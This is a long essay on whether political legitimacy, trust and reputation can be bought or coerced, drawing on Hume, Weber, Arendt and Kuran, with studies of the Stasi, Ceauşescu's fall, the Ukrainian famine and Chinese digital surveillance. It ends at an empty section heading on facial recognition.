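# Whether Legitimacy, Trust and Reputation Can Be Bought or Seized

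## What legitimacy, trust and reputation are, and why they may resist purchase or seizure

In every state a few people govern many, and the many mostly obey. Political philosophers have tried for centuries to explain why. Their explanations also bear on whether someone with money or an army can use it to gain willing acceptance. This is easy to attempt, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked, because a paid or frightened follower looks much like a convinced one.

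The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in *Of the First Principles of Government*, where he wrote that nothing was more surprising than "the easiness with which the many are governed by the few". The ruled always outnumber their rulers and would win a trial of strength, so rulers depend entirely on what people think, which Hume called opinion. He thought this was as true of a military despotism as of the freest republic.

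Hume conceded that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", against their wishes. But the sultan relied on his mamluks, a corps of slave soldiers, to do this, and the emperor on his Praetorian Guard, and a ruler had to lead those men "like men, by their opinion". A ruler can therefore use force in place of opinion to control the population only if opinion still keeps his soldiers loyal.

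Hume divided opinion into three sorts. Opinion of interest is the sense that government is useful in general, and that the present one is about as good as any that could easily replace it. Opinion of right to power is the belief that these rulers have a claim to rule. Hume thought a government's age did most to produce this belief, since people grow attached to an old government and even to old names. Opinion of right to property is the belief that owners have a claim to what they own. Hume granted that property had a good deal of influence, but he thought writers who made it the foundation of all government went too far.

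Reward and fear are secondary in this scheme because each depends on existing authority. People look for favors from their friends, not from someone who has no office and no prospect of one. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people by himself, and any further power he has depends on what his subjects think or on what Hume called "the presumed opinion of others". A subject may privately think that the tyrant has no right to rule and still obey because he supposes that everyone else will.

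Hume also argued that wealth can enlarge a claim to power that people already recognize, but cannot create one. In his view, a class may own much of a country for ages without any share in its government, because the public would never back a rich man who simply claimed an office. If the constitution already gives that class a small share of power, its members can stretch the share until it matches their property, as he thought the English House of Commons had done.

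### The terms

Legitimacy is the belief among people subject to an authority that it has the right to rule. Football players, for example, accept a penalty they think is wrong because awarding penalties is the referee's job. Trust is willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check, as when a family leaves its house keys with a neighbor. Reputation is what others believe about an agent's qualities, based on its past conduct and what third parties say. For example, a newcomer to a town picks a mechanic because two colleagues have told her he doesn't invent repairs.

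Legitimacy, trust and reputation can exist without one another, and none of them is the same as popularity or competence. The economists Avner Greif and Jared Rubin (2022), in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, illustrate this with two American presidents. They count James Buchanan among the country's least effective presidents, yet most of the population accepted that he was the president. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, was one of the most effective, but many Southern Democrats denied that he was legitimate.

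Lincoln's case also shows why legitimacy as a belief should be separated from rightful authority, which is a moral matter. He had won an election under the constitution, and his opponents' disbelief did not cancel the result. A population can also sincerely believe in a ruler who has no good claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls legitimacy as a belief the descriptive concept and rightful authority the normative one. In *Critical Responsiveness*, the political theorist Enzo Rossi similarly argues that a survey finding a match between a regime and its subjects' values does not by itself establish whether those subjects have reason to support it.

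Philosophers disagree about how wide the gap is. Thomas Hobbes, writing in the seventeenth century, saw hardly any. He argued that people who promise obedience to a conqueror under threat give him as good a title as a sovereign they had chosen freely, so long as he protects them. John Locke required consent, and held that even consent could not justify a ruler who broke natural law. David Beetham, a modern critic of purely descriptive accounts, took a position in between. He held that a ruler is legitimate when the ruled could justify his power by their own standards, which is a stricter test than whether they say they believe in him.

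Acceptance is compliance that would continue if the threat or payment behind it stopped. It is broader than legitimacy, since people might keep complying from habit or convenience. The concept is useful in judging actual cases partly because outsiders can sometimes observe acceptance.

### Withdrawn obedience, belief and violence

Two centuries before Hume, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie asked much the same question and gave an angrier answer. *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552 and printed only after his death, argues that a tyrant has no power except what his subjects give him. They supply the eyes he uses to spy on them and the arms he uses to beat them. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie wrote. In his view, they need not attack the tyrant, because he will fall like a colossus without its pedestal if they stop supporting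 him.

A nation can free itself if everyone stops obeying, but a person who refuses alone goes to prison, and each person has to decide without knowing what the rest will do. La Boétie's first explanation for why people go on serving was custom, since people whose parents lived under tyranny take it for the natural state of things. He also described a pyramid of profit in which five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold posts under the six hundred, and the chain continues down to millions. On this account, money does sustain a tyranny by buying accomplices, but La Boétie thought they gave the tyrant poor protection. He claimed that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than had escaped danger with their guards' help.

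In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. People obey from habit, affection, ideals and calculation of gain, but Weber thought that even together these motives were an unreliable basis for authority. Normally people also believe that the authority is legitimate, on one of three grounds. Under legal authority, people obey whoever holds an office under valid rules, such as a tax inspector. Traditional authority rests on long custom and belongs to the person whom custom puts in place. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to someone's exceptional gifts, which the leader has to keep demonstrating. Weber saw a trace of this in imperial China, where a drought or flood obliged the emperor to do public penance and could even force him to abdicate.

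Max Weber doubted that money could replace legitimacy. He thought that a ruler's relationship with his staff was unstable if they served him purely for material gain. He also distinguished economic power from authority. A big bank may be able to push other banks into a cartel, but in his view it has authority over them only if it can issue orders and expect the other banks to obey because they are orders, whatever their content.

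In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber said that fear, hope and interests of every sort drive much actual obedience. Some people fake loyalty because it benefits them, and others submit because they are helpless. A ruler whose guards share his interests, and whose subjects cannot resist, may even drop the pretense of a right to rule. Yet Weber added that some basis of authority still has to connect the ruler with the guards, and that the type of authority shapes the whole regime. Hume had made the same concession.

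Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist, distinguished power from violence in *Reflections on Violence* (1969). She complained that writers from left to right treated violence as merely the most extreme form of power. For Arendt, power is a group's ability to act together, and it lasts as long as the group does, while violence depends on tools. A robber with a knife gets faster and less questioning obedience than any parliament, but nobody supports him. In the book version, *On Violence* (1970), she wrote, "Violence can destroy power; it is utterly incapable of creating it."

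Her evidence comes mostly from revolutions. Governments have always been better armed than rebels, yet some revolutions succeed because soldiers and police stop obeying. In the Hungarian revolution, weapons changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle traveled to Germany to see his generals. According to Arendt, he needed their support, could not secure it by command alone, and made concessions to get it.

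Part of her claim is true by definition. If "power" means people acting together willingly, a gun cannot create it. History could disprove her prediction that people ruled by force will not come to support their ruler, and that a victor who relies on force loses support he already had. She accepted that force can win. She thought Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin or Hitler. An invader can dominate a country, but will usually look for local collaborators at once, because domination is hard without any local support.

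Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Only robot soldiers could change that, she wrote, by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Hume, La Boétie, Weber and Arendt all conclude that a ruler ultimately depends on the opinion of the armed staff, so none of their accounts would cover a ruler who needed no human staff.

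### Why payment and fear may spoil what they produce

The older arguments are about what rulers need, but they don't fully explain why a rich or well-armed ruler can't just manufacture it. Three mechanisms might explain that, and all depend on what an onlooker can learn from someone else's behavior.

Praise stops being informative when it is bought. Suppose a woman asks a colleague to recommend a dentist. The answer is useful because the colleague would have named somebody else if the dentist were bad. If the dentist pays for recommendations, the colleague gives the same answer whether the dentist is good or bad, so the woman learns nothing from it. Online reviews have provided the data to calculate how much praise a seller can buy before readers start to discount all of it.

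Fear makes obedience poor evidence of support. If people lose their jobs for staying at home, a crowd will turn out for a hated ruler as well as a popular one, so nobody can tell from its size whether the ruler is popular. The ruler cannot tell either, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma.

The remaining mechanism is endorsement by a third party, which counts only if the third party could have refused it. Greif and Rubin apply this to legitimating agents, meaning bodies such as churches or parliaments whose approval leads others to accept a ruler. Praise from an agent the ruler controls gives the public no new information, but condemnation from that agent is a strong signal because the agent risks so much by speaking against him. A ruler who brings a church wholly under his control therefore loses most of the benefit of its approval and can still be harmed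 by its condemnation.

These mechanisms have limits. Each depends on what the audience knows. If the dentist pays in secret, the recommendation works until somebody finds out, so a sensible buyer of praise will also spend money on concealment. Acceptance can also be gained through a bargain. A ruler can offer an independent church or parliament a say over policy in return for its approval, and the approval still counts because the body could have refused. In Greif and Rubin's model, however, each request for approval strengthens that body's bargaining position in the next negotiation. And a ruler who wants only grain and labor may get both from people who think he has no right to rule.

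Power taken by force may also become legitimate over time. Hume thought that a government's age leads people to believe it has a right to rule, and La Boétie thought that people born under a master stop noticing him. If they were right, this can happen when the conqueror's rule outlasts the people who remember the seizure. None of the three mechanisms rules this out. A grandchild who pays the conqueror's tax because everyone always has, for example, isn't sending a false signal.

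The social theorist Jon Elster described a different obstacle in *States that are Essentially by-products*. He argued that some psychological and social states come about only as side effects of actions taken for other ends, because trying to produce them prevents them. His example in the *Sour Grapes* version is spontaneity, which a person cannot achieve by working at it. Other such states involve an audience. Elster remarked that words like "wisdom" and "dignity" sound faintly ridiculous when people apply them to themselves. He called trying to bring such states about an "excess of will" and considered it a form of hubris.

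Rulers can seek legitimacy deliberately and still gain it. Weber observed that every system of authority tries to cultivate belief in its right to rule, and many have gained believers. But visible effort to win admiration plausibly counts against the person making it, because it gives onlookers another explanation for whatever he does. A mechanic gets a reputation for honesty by doing honest repairs for people who want their cars fixed. If customers knew she did honest repairs only when a reviewer was in the shop, those repairs wouldn't give her that reputation.

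### Whether legitimacy explains anything

Some political scientists think the whole discussion rests on a word that explains nothing. Xavier Márquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, argues that scholars who explain a regime's stability by its legitimacy obscure several different and often inconsistent accounts of why people obey. Márquez would have social scientists describe the particular mechanism at work in each place instead, though the word may be fine in ordinary public talk.

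The older writers give at least three reasons why people might obey without believing in a right to rule. The first is coordination. Drivers keep to one side of the road because other drivers do, whatever they think of the highway authority, and Hume's subject likewise obeys because he presumes others support the ruler. The second is habit, which La Boétie compared to a horse that first bites the bit and later prances in its harness. The third is lack of alternatives, which Weber acknowledged when he wrote of people who submit because they see no acceptable way out. An analyst who groups all three under "legitimacy" will miss how differently they respond to change. Obedience that rests on coordination can collapse within days once people see others stop, while habit should wear away slowly. People who obeyed for want of an alternative will leave when a rival appears.

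Robert Farley (2013), in *Aztec Legitimacy*, repeats an example from Márquez. The Mexica of central Mexico greeted a new ruler with a speech urging him to behave well, because once they had selected him he was already "our lord, our executioner and our enemy". People who talk this way recognize an office, but it is hard to tell from the phrase whether they also think its holder has a right to their obedience or simply expect him to kill those who refuse it. The word "legitimacy" would cover both readings.

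The main reply is that rule by punishment is expensive. It needs police, prisons and inspectors, and Greif and Rubin point out that a ruler has to pay for them even if he never punishes anybody, since otherwise the threat isn't credible. Subjects who believe he has a right to rule comply when nobody is watching and when he is weakest. During an invasion, people may doubt that the ruler will still be there next year to punish or reward them, so fear and greed give them little reason to stand by him, but belief in his right to rule still gives them one. If that is correct, legitimacy has an observable effect that neither fear nor payment has.

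Greif and Rubin cite a study by the economist Eric Chaney of Egypt between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries. When the Nile rose much too high or too low, hunger threatened and the sultan lacked the resources for relief. In those years he was much less likely to replace the leading religious authorities, and he gave in to the head judge's demands for decrees against beer, hashish and prostitution. Sultans evidently valued religious backing most when they had little else to offer. This does not show that their subjects believed in them, because a judge would have had the same influence over a sultan if he could coordinate a hungry city to take to the streets.

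Greif and Rubin concede that legitimacy can work even if many people feel no moral duty to comply, so long as most think that others feel one. Márquez could fairly call that coordination and ask what the word "legitimacy" adds. It adds something only if some people comply because they believe the ruler has a right to rule, and such people are hard to identify from the outside. Thomas (2013), writing on international law, discusses the same difficulty of distinguishing legitimacy from coercion, self-interest and habit. Coercion and self-interest no longer explain obedience after an army leaves or payments end, so people who still obey do so from habit, because they see no better alternative, or because they think they should.

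## East Germany and Romania: how repression hid its own failure

In August 1968 the Romanian Communist leader Nicolae Ceauşescu denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia from Bucharest's Palace Square, and tens of thousands of people cheered. In December 1989 he condemned unrest in the western Romanian city of Timişoara from a balcony in Bucharest, and a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled jeered him. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the video shows his shock. He and his wife Elena were dead within four days.

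Ceauşescu apparently had no idea how unpopular he was, and he could not have learned it from the size of a crowd that the Party had summoned.

The East German government put much more effort into finding out what people thought. It founded the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, in 1950, and greatly expanded it after strikes and demonstrations in June 1953 took the leadership by surprise. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that by the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers. Together they made up about one in every 75 East Germans.

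The informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbors and colleagues. Stasi officers picked them and usually turned volunteers away. The Stasi very rarely forced anyone to inform. Some informers believed in socialism, and others wanted help with their careers. After an informer's report, a student might lose a university place or a worker might lose a promotion. The Stasi also spread half-true stories to ruin people's reputations. Even so, dissent grew through the 1980s. The Berlin Wall fell on November 9, 1989, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

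The Stasi had collected a great deal of information about individuals, but a file on what someone had told a colleague did not show whether he would join a march if a thousand others were already marching. Ordinary East Germans were no better informed. Gehlbach and colleagues cite the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, who argued that people learned how widespread the discontent was only when the public turned out to protest.

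### Wintrobe's dilemma and Kuran's cascade

Ronald Wintrobe described the ruler's side of this problem, the dictator's dilemma, in his 1998 book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*. He argued that because frightened subjects hide their views, the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

Dictators can partly solve this problem with money. In a review of the book, Caplan (1999) explains that Wintrobe's dictators divide their resources between repressing opponents and rewarding followers. They pay followers more than those followers could earn elsewhere, so that followers have something to lose if they are disloyal. This works better for a dictator than for a company, because someone the dictator dismisses has few other places to go. On this account, Stalin used terror to remove old Bolsheviks who were loyal to the party or to one another, and replaced them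 with an elite he had created.

This kind of loyalty is not acceptance, and it does little to solve the information problem, since a well-paid official has an extra reason to look devoted. Caplan objected that Wintrobe relied too much on material interest. If a government builds a bridge, its critics can drive over it too, so nobody has a selfish reason to support the government in return. He thought people took political positions largely to express what they believed, even at some risk.

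In March 1988, the economist Timur Kuran presented colleagues with a theory that combined self-interest with the wish to speak honestly. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he asked why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions had surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. He answered that people who disliked their government hid their dislike while the opposition looked weak, which he called preference falsification.

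In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference, x, between 0 (the government's position) and 1 (the opposition's). S is the share of the public, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. Siding with the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x), and siding with the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x). F and f are the social rewards of belonging to the opposition and the government camp, and each grows with the size of that camp. N is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks.

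A person changes sides when joining the opposition becomes worth more to them than staying with the government. As S rises, joining becomes more attractive and staying less so, and each person's threshold is the level of S at which they switch. The threshold is low for people who hate the government and high for people who sincerely like it. Nobody in the model weighs the benefits of living under a better government, because one person's choice has almost no effect on who rules.

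Suppose eight workers are at a compulsory rally. Each will jeer only after hearing a certain number of others do so, and their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The first worker jeers whatever happens, but everyone else needs to hear at least two people, so he remains alone and the rally goes on as planned. Now suppose the police mistreat the brother of a worker whose threshold is 2, and her threshold falls to 1. She joins the first man. Two people are now jeering, which is enough for the other worker with a threshold of 2. He brings in the worker with a threshold of 3, and so on until all eight are jeering.

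The average threshold has fallen only from about 3.6 to 3.5, so a perfect opinion poll would have found almost no change in the workers' mood. If the most timid worker's threshold had instead dropped from 7 to 2, a much larger change, the first man would still have been jeering alone. To foresee the outcome, a secret police force would need to know each worker's threshold.

The Party's rally in Bucharest may have made this worse for Ceauşescu, because people who had kept their opinions to themselves at home could hear one another in the square.

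Kuran had good evidence that revolutions come as a surprise. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fled. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against him from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported some disorders but "nothing serious". Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, his later article on 1989. He argued that by hiding their dislike, people gave governments they despised "an aura of invincibility" and misled even themselves.

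The theory is much better at explaining surprise than at predicting revolutions. Nobody can observe the thresholds beforehand, so a calm country might be one protester away from a revolt, or its people might be content. Kuran acknowledged that hindsight easily misleads, because people reveal old grievances once a government has fallen, and a historian can use them to make the fall look inevitable.

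### When repression makes a ruler less secure

Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from his premise, because repression may leave a ruler ignorant but also gives him the means to crush an uprising he failed to foresee. Gehlbach and colleagues built a simple game between a ruler and an opposition to find out when each effect matters more.

The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither side knows which. Both initially believe he is popular with probability p. They then see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. The signal always shows support if he is popular, but it also shows support with probability q if he is unpopular, because some citizens conceal their views. More repression raises q.

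Next the ruler decides whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing them guarantees his survival but is costly, though less so in a more repressive state, which already has the forces on its payroll. If he doesn't mobilize, the opposition can challenge him, but it gives up k to do so, where power is worth 1. The challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular.

When the signal is bad, everyone knows the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilizes and survives. A good signal is harder to interpret because an unpopular ruler can get one too. If p is the prior probability that the ruler is popular, and q is the probability that an unpopular ruler gets a good signal, then the probability that he is popular after a good signal is p / (p + (1 − p)q). A more repressive state has a higher q, which makes cheering weaker evidence of popularity.

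Suppose the probability that a ruler is popular is p = 0.3, and the opposition's cost of challenging him is k = 0.4. After seeing a cheering crowd, the opposition holds back if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that he is popular. It will think so as long as q is no higher than (0.4/0.6) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.29. Up to that point, the ruler can leave his forces in barracks because the cheering is enough to deter a challenge.

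When q is above 0.29, the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilized, so he has to decide whether to mobilize. Suppose he loses 1 − q by mobilizing and keeps a net value of q. If q is 0.4, mobilizing is worth 0.4, while the probability that the cheering is sincere is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.28), or about 0.52, so he does better by gambling that he is popular. The two options are equally good when q is about 0.47, and above that he mobilizes. His overall chance of survival, counting good and bad signals, changes as follows.

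| Chance (q) that an unpopular ruler sees support | Ruler's choice after seeing support | Opposition's choice | Ruler's overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.29 | Does not mobilize | Holds back | 100% |
| 0.29 to 0.47 | Does not mobilize | Challenges | Falls from 80% to 67% |
| Above 0.47 | Mobilizes | Holds back | 100% |

Repression lowers the ruler's chance of survival only in the middle range. When repression is above that range, the ruler knows that cheering is not evidence of support and calls out his forces anyway, which has become easy. This is why Gehlbach and colleagues reject the idea that more repression always means less security. If p were above about 0.47, with the other numbers unchanged, there would be no middle range.

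After subtracting the cost of mobilizing, this ruler's expected payoff is about 0.64 when q is 0.29. Slightly more repression cuts it to 0.44, because the opposition stops believing that the cheering is sincere, and the payoff doesn't return to 0.64 until q also reaches 0.64. A ruler who cannot repress that heavily does better with milder repression.

Semicompetitive elections, in which opponents can run but the ruler tilts the contest, can reduce the danger. A victory has to persuade the opposition that the ruler is popular, and it can't do that if he could never lose. In the model, he arranges always to win if he is popular and sometimes to win if he isn't. When q is 0.4, he can win about 71% of the time when he is unpopular, and a victory still leaves the opposition 60% sure that he is popular, just enough to keep it at home. After a cheering crowd, such an election raises his chance of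 surviving without mobilizing from 52% to 86%.

He still runs a risk, because a defeat shows everyone that he is unpopular. Gehlbach and colleagues mention Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland, who lost at the polls and had to give up power. Ceauşescu could not have used this method without changing the system. Romanian ballots listed only candidates from an official "national front", so his victories showed nothing about his popularity.

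Elections can increase repression or reduce it, depending on how hard it is to build a police state. With the numbers above, a ruler who can push q no higher than 0.6 would choose 0.29 without elections and 0.5 with them, because a credible victory makes up for less credible cheering. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the published version of the paper, emphasizes this result. But a ruler who could push q to 0.66 would choose 0.66 without elections and 0.5 with them.

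The model fits Romania imperfectly because it assumes the security forces will obey and win. Troops had already fired on protesters in Timişoara before Ceauşescu spoke, and the army changed sides the day after the speech. Hume would have expected a ruler to fall when he lost the opinion of his soldiers. Gehlbach and colleagues mention a "punisher's dilemma", in which bigger threats to a ruler force him to pay his enforcers more, but they leave it out of their model. It's also unclear how much the crowd itself decided the outcome. *Uncivil Society*, a history of the 1989 collapses, notes that people often describe Romania's as a coup or a stolen revolution.

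### Why a frightened ruler chooses worse advisers

A ruler who can't trust crowds may not get good information from his advisers either. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), even a perfectly rational ruler cuts himself off from it through his choice of advisers.

The dictator in their model has to choose between a safe policy, which requires him to give something up, and a risky one, which requires no sacrifice but brings him down if his regime is vulnerable. He can't tell whether it is, so he appoints an adviser to find out. The adviser's competence is the probability that he judges the regime's vulnerability correctly, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty).

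A highly competent adviser knows when the dictator is vulnerable, and so when a betrayal would work. If he sympathizes with the opposition, he can tell the dictator that all is well, let him choose the risky policy, and hope for a good job under the next government. A less competent adviser with the same sympathies isn't sure the dictator would fall, so he stays loyal. The dictator therefore has to give up some competence to get loyalty.

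Repression lowers the chance that anyone will challenge a ruler soon, but it also gives him a reputation for ruthlessness, so whoever overthrows him has a stronger reason to kill him. Because losing office becomes more dangerous, he values loyalty more, and the advice he receives gets worse. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble".

Their main example is Vladimir Putin. They write that before invading Ukraine in February 2022, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support the decision, and that over the years he had given senior government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards. They also list the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. All three invasions were disasters, so a fair test would also have to count the dictators whose gambles succeeded.

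Egorov and Sonin cite better evidence from several studies that found the trade-off between loyalty and competence in actual appointments, and from research showing that autocrats' policies tend to get worse late in their rule. Spain's Francisco Franco is a partial exception, since he brought in capable economic reformers in the late 1950s. But Egorov and Sonin point out that he had sharply reduced repression first, as their theory would predict.

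Outsiders can't easily tell whether a dictator's advisers are incompetent or scared. Wintrobe's dilemma would also explain why able officials who know that a war is a mistake don't dare to say so.

### What control does to people

A ruler might accept poor information if repression at least made people cooperative. Researchers have measured how repression affects behavior both in the laboratory and in places where it occurred, and the laboratory evidence is weaker.

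The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment in 2006 on what they called the hidden costs of control. One player, the agent, has 120 units of experimental money and decides how much to give to another, the principal, who receives twice that amount. Before the agent decides, the principal can set a minimum transfer, such as 10 units.

Control makes selfish agents give something, but it may offend generous ones and lead them to give less. Suppose a selfish agent would give nothing freely and 10 units under control, while a generous agent would give 30 freely but only 10 under control. The principal gains 10 units from each selfish agent and loses 20 from each generous one, so control backfires if more than a third of agents are generous. Falk and Kosfeld found that the losses outweighed the gains.

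Later experiments gave a weaker result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, also found that some agents gave less under control, but described their study as an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 subjects. The effect appeared again, but it was usually too small to cancel much of the benefit of control.

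Ziegelmeyer and colleagues got a different result when they used questionnaires to ask people how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces. The replies resembled those in the original research. The hidden costs of control also outweighed the benefits in a version of the experiment with 228 subjects who received a flat fee however they played. People seem to resent control more readily when acting on the resentment doesn't reduce their pay. In any case, a small compulsory payment in a laboratory is very different from having an informer in the family.

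Lichter and colleagues studied whether East Germans from heavily watched counties differed from other East Germans after reunification. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers in places where people were already discontented.

The researchers got around this by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Berlin decided almost everything for the whole country, but the Stasi's district offices could choose their own methods, and some recruited far more informers than others. The neighboring counties therefore had the same laws and similar economies but could have quite different levels of spying. The researchers predicted each county's level of spying from the average in the rest of its district, so that the county's own troubles would not distort the result. They also accounted for older differences, such as the strength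 of the 1953 uprising and the votes in the 1933 election.

The average county had about 38 active informers for every 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of 14 across counties. The researchers linked these figures to a long-running survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, using the county where each person had lived before the Wall fell.

Fourteen extra informers per 10,000 people lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation in surveys from 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi disappeared. They also cut individual income by 84 euros a month and increased the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from more heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less inclined to vote, though living under a hated dictatorship might instead have made them keener to defend democracy.

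The estimated effect on trust is modest, and it depends on the border comparison being fair. A zealous Stasi chief may have done other harm besides recruiting informers, and historians aren't sure why some districts had so many more informers than others. The comparison could also understate the total damage. If knowing that the Stasi existed made all East Germans more suspicious, comparing two East German counties would not capture that effect.

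### Loyalty that lasted as long as the threat

The Stasi study measured trust after the regime had gone. A study of Ukraine comes closer to testing acceptance, because it follows the same places both when Moscow could punish disloyalty and when it couldn't.

In 1932–34 more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine, about a tenth of the population, died in a famine. After poor harvests, Stalin's officials searched houses for food and confiscated it, cut off supplies to villages that had missed their grain quotas, and stopped villagers from leaving to look for food. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) compares 386 Ukrainian districts to see how the famine affected their loyalty to Moscow over the next eight decades.

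They faced a problem like the one in East Germany, since officials might have starved disloyal districts on purpose. So they used the part of the death toll predicted by unusual weather in 1931 and 1932, which had nothing to do with local politics. People in the areas with the worst weather were more likely to call the famine a deliberate Soviet attempt to destroy Ukrainians, even though the weather had contributed to the deaths there. The effects below are in standard deviations, for a doubling of the famine death rate.

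| Period | Moscow's ability to punish | Measure of disloyalty | Effect of the famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Mostly weak | Scarcity of Soviet partisan camps | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | Strong | Votes against the only candidate | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Mostly weak | Anti-Soviet protests | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Weak | Votes against pro-Russian parties | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Weak | Protests against a pro-Russian president | +0.50 |

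Districts that had suffered more from the famine were more obedient while Moscow could punish them and more hostile when it couldn't. Under Stalin and for some years after his death, they cast fewer votes against the official candidate, in elections where the ballot was rarely secret. An observer in 1950 might have concluded that the famine had made these districts loyal.

Voting and guerrilla war are different activities, so some of the contrast could come from the choice of measures. Rozenas and Zhukov therefore looked for changes within a single measure. While Germany occupied Ukraine and looked likely to win the war, Soviet partisans had more trouble operating in the districts that the famine had hit hardest. By 1944, after the Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk the previous year, the partisans met less opposition there than elsewhere. This was probably because the inhabitants could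 see that Stalin's secret police were coming back, not because they had come to like him.

A 2017 survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine found a similar pattern. Where Russian-backed separatists had never been in control, people whose relatives had died in the famine were 0.38 points more opposed to pro-Russian forces on a five-point scale. In places the separatists had held for 90 days, the difference was close to zero. Respondents there may still have hated the separatists but thought it unwise to tell an interviewer.

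The evidence on soldiers is mixed. Rozenas and Zhukov found that men from famine-stricken districts were somewhat more likely to desert, defect or fall into enemy hands in the Second World War, but the result was statistically weak. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024) used more than 100 million Red Army records and found that soldiers from places with more prewar repression were less likely to shirk and more likely to fight to the death. They also won fewer medals for personal bravery, which the researchers took as a sign that repression had produced obedience at the expense of initiative. We would expect this obedience if loyalty depended on the threat of punishment, because an army can punish a soldier much more reliably than it can punish an occupied village.

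Repression can also defeat armed opponents if it is brutal enough. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, studied more than 35,000 incidents of government violence in Chechnya, a region of southern Russia that had tried to break away, and looked for the same pattern in 71 countries. Low and moderate government violence increased rebel attacks. Attacks declined once the violence passed a threshold, because the rebels could no longer replace the people they lost. The threshold varied by place, and many governments were unable or unwilling to reach it.

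Zhukov argues that a government that wins this way has to keep its repressive policies in place, because a new challenger could take advantage if it relaxed them. Russian and Soviet governments spent two centuries suppressing revolt in Chechnya, including by disarming the population and deporting it en masse, but war broke out there again in the 1990s.

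## China: whether AI surveillance solves the ruler's information problem

The Stasi had many informers but could not predict who would join a march. Chinese police rely much less on informers and can follow people through cameras, identity checks and internet monitoring. A ruler might learn from this who his enemies are, or what the public thinks of him. Knowing these things would not make people loyal, but a ruler who knew enough might be able to govern without their loyalty.

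### Finding the people who would start a protest

In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national system of digital surveillance. Its first phase combined population databases and internet monitoring with identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and its second added street cameras. The police also keep a list of people they consider a threat to stability. If a petitioner on the list books a train to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him.

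*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that digital surveillance gives a dictator less reason to placate the general population. A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people has to placate everyone, for example with clinics and pensions. This doesn't win over the committed opponents, but it makes the others less likely to join them. Once he can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than placating everyone.

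Kuran's model shows why this could work. In the earlier example of eight workers at a rally, the jeering depends on one man who will jeer even if nobody else does. If the police keep him at home, the other seven will stay quiet however much they hate the ruler, so the police don't need to know their thresholds.

Xu compared about 2,860 Chinese counties before and after they got the technology. Around 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005. Their counties then spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than counties elsewhere, after allowing for earlier differences. A more conservative method gave an increase of 3.6%. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the same counties. This shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the extra security spending cannot explain all of it.

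For the second phase, Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The average county detained only one activist every seven or eight years, and the rate nearly doubled in counties that piloted the new camera systems. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggested that the police might have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not distinguish between these explanations with the data.

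These figures are about finding hostile people and do not measure loyalty. If anything, the welfare results suggest that local officials who could find their enemies made less effort to satisfy everyone else.

### Facial recognition and later protests

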